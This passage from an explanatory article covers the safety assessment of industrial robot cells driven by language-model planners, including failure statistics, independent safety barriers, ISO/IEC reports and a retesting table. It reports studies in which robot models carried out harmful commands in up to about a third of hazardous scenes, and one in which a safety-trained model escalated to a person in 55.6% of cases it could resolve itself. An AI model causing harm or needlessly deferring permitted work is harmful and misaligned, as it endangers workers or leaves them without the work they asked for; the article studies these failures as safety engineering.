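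If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ. The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing with 95% confidence that a cell meets it would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one cell running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred identical cells. If one dangerous failure occurred during the test, the total required would rise to 4.7 million hours.

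Simulation makes testing faster. A planner that sends 60 commands an hour would need about 180 million test commands without a dangerous error. At two seconds each, a thousand copies of the model could complete them in just over four days. But the simulated situations have to occur in the same proportions as on the real bench, including the ones nobody has thought of. Simulation is still excellent for finding mistakes, because a single dangerous command proves that something needs fixing.

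### Protection that does not depend on the planner

The evidence that people are safe therefore has to come from functions that work whatever the planner does. Suppose a scanner and a safety controller with performance level d stop the arm when somebody is too close. The accidents they are meant to prevent can then happen only if the safety function has already failed when the planner sends a dangerous command. If the plant repairs the cell after each such accident, these accidents cannot happen more often than the safety function fails, which is less than once in a million hours. This limit holds however often the planner sends dangerous commands.

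Engineers can support this claim without running the cell for centuries. They can use manufacturers' failure data for the scanners and controllers, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. But the calculation assumes that no single fault can disable both the planner and the protection, which could happen if both relied on the same camera.

The function also covers only the hazards it was designed for. A scanner doesn't prevent a short circuit in a battery module, so the disassembly cell needs other barriers, such as covered terminals, insulated tools and a temperature sensor that raises the alarm when a battery cell overheats. For every unsafe command in the STPA table, engineers can ask what would still protect the worker if the planner sent that command at the worst possible moment.

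Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* similarly recommends connecting the company's robot models to separate safety-critical controllers that avoid collisions and regulate force.

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers this arrangement. But Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an explainer from a certification body, points out that a technical report offers guidance, not mandatory requirements. A supplier's claim to follow it therefore doesn't show that the supplier has passed a test.

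Its successor, TS 22440, is due to include requirements. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is to contain them, and the committee registered it as a project in May 2024. Its planned scope includes using AI to verify safety functions and how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

### An order for the assessment

The assessment of the gearbox station or the battery cell could proceed in the following order. The steps are a synthesis and do not come from a standard.

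1. Define the permitted tasks, parts, tools and areas, and everybody who may enter, including cleaners and maintenance staff. Record the versions of the model, the prompt and the ontology.
2. Have people who know the work list the hazards, using FMEA for the parts and STPA for the commands. Then let a language model suggest additions.
3. For each hazard, assume that the planner sends the worst command it can. Name the barrier that still works. If there isn't one, change the design.
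4. Test the barriers on the real cell with the planner switched off. Measure stopping distances and contact forces with the heaviest and sharpest parts, and cut the power while the gripper is holding a load.
5. Test the planner with ordinary, ambiguous, impossible and dangerous requests, while it controls the arm and not just in a questionnaire. Report the number of independent trials along with the errors.
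6. Check whether workers notice a wrong plan and know how to stop the arm.
7. Start with low speeds and a few tasks. Record every protective stop and every correction, and compare them with the hazard list.

Step 4 comes before step 5 so that good results from the planner do not tempt anybody to weaken the barriers.

Later changes do not all require the whole procedure:

| Change | Repeat | What can usually stand |
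|---|---|---|
| Model version or setting | All planner tests and the calibration of when it asks for help | Barrier tests, if the model has no access to the safety settings |
| Prompt | All planner tests, including the dangerous requests | Barrier tests, on the same condition |
| New part or tool in the ontology | Hazard analysis, grip and force measurements for that item, and planner tests that use it | Stopping distances, if weight and speed stay within the tested range |
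| Changed rule in the ontology | The analysis behind the rule, and every stored test plan that it could accept or reject | Barrier tests, if no barrier uses the rule |
| Scanner, safety controller, speed or force limit | Hazard analysis and all affected barrier tests | Tests of how the planner interprets requests |

Even a small change to the prompt can justify repeating all the planner tests. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, the rate of harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Deleting such a sentence to save tokens could raise the rate.

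An upgrade can also make a robot more dangerous by making it more capable. Chang and colleagues trained π0.5, a robot control model, further on harmless tasks, and the share of hazardous scenes in which it caused harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%, because it could now do what people asked. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on safety examples, its overall score on sequences of events doubled to 27.4%, but it called for a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have resolved itself, up from 7.1%. A plant should therefore compare the old and new versions separately on each kind of request before it accepts the upgrade.

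The plant does not always choose when to upgrade. Utomo reports that Google set August 31, 2026, as the shutdown date for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, released that April, and that the current robotics models have no stable version. A plant that rents such a model has to plan on repeating the planner tests every few months. A plant using downloaded weights can keep the old version running until the new one passes the tests.
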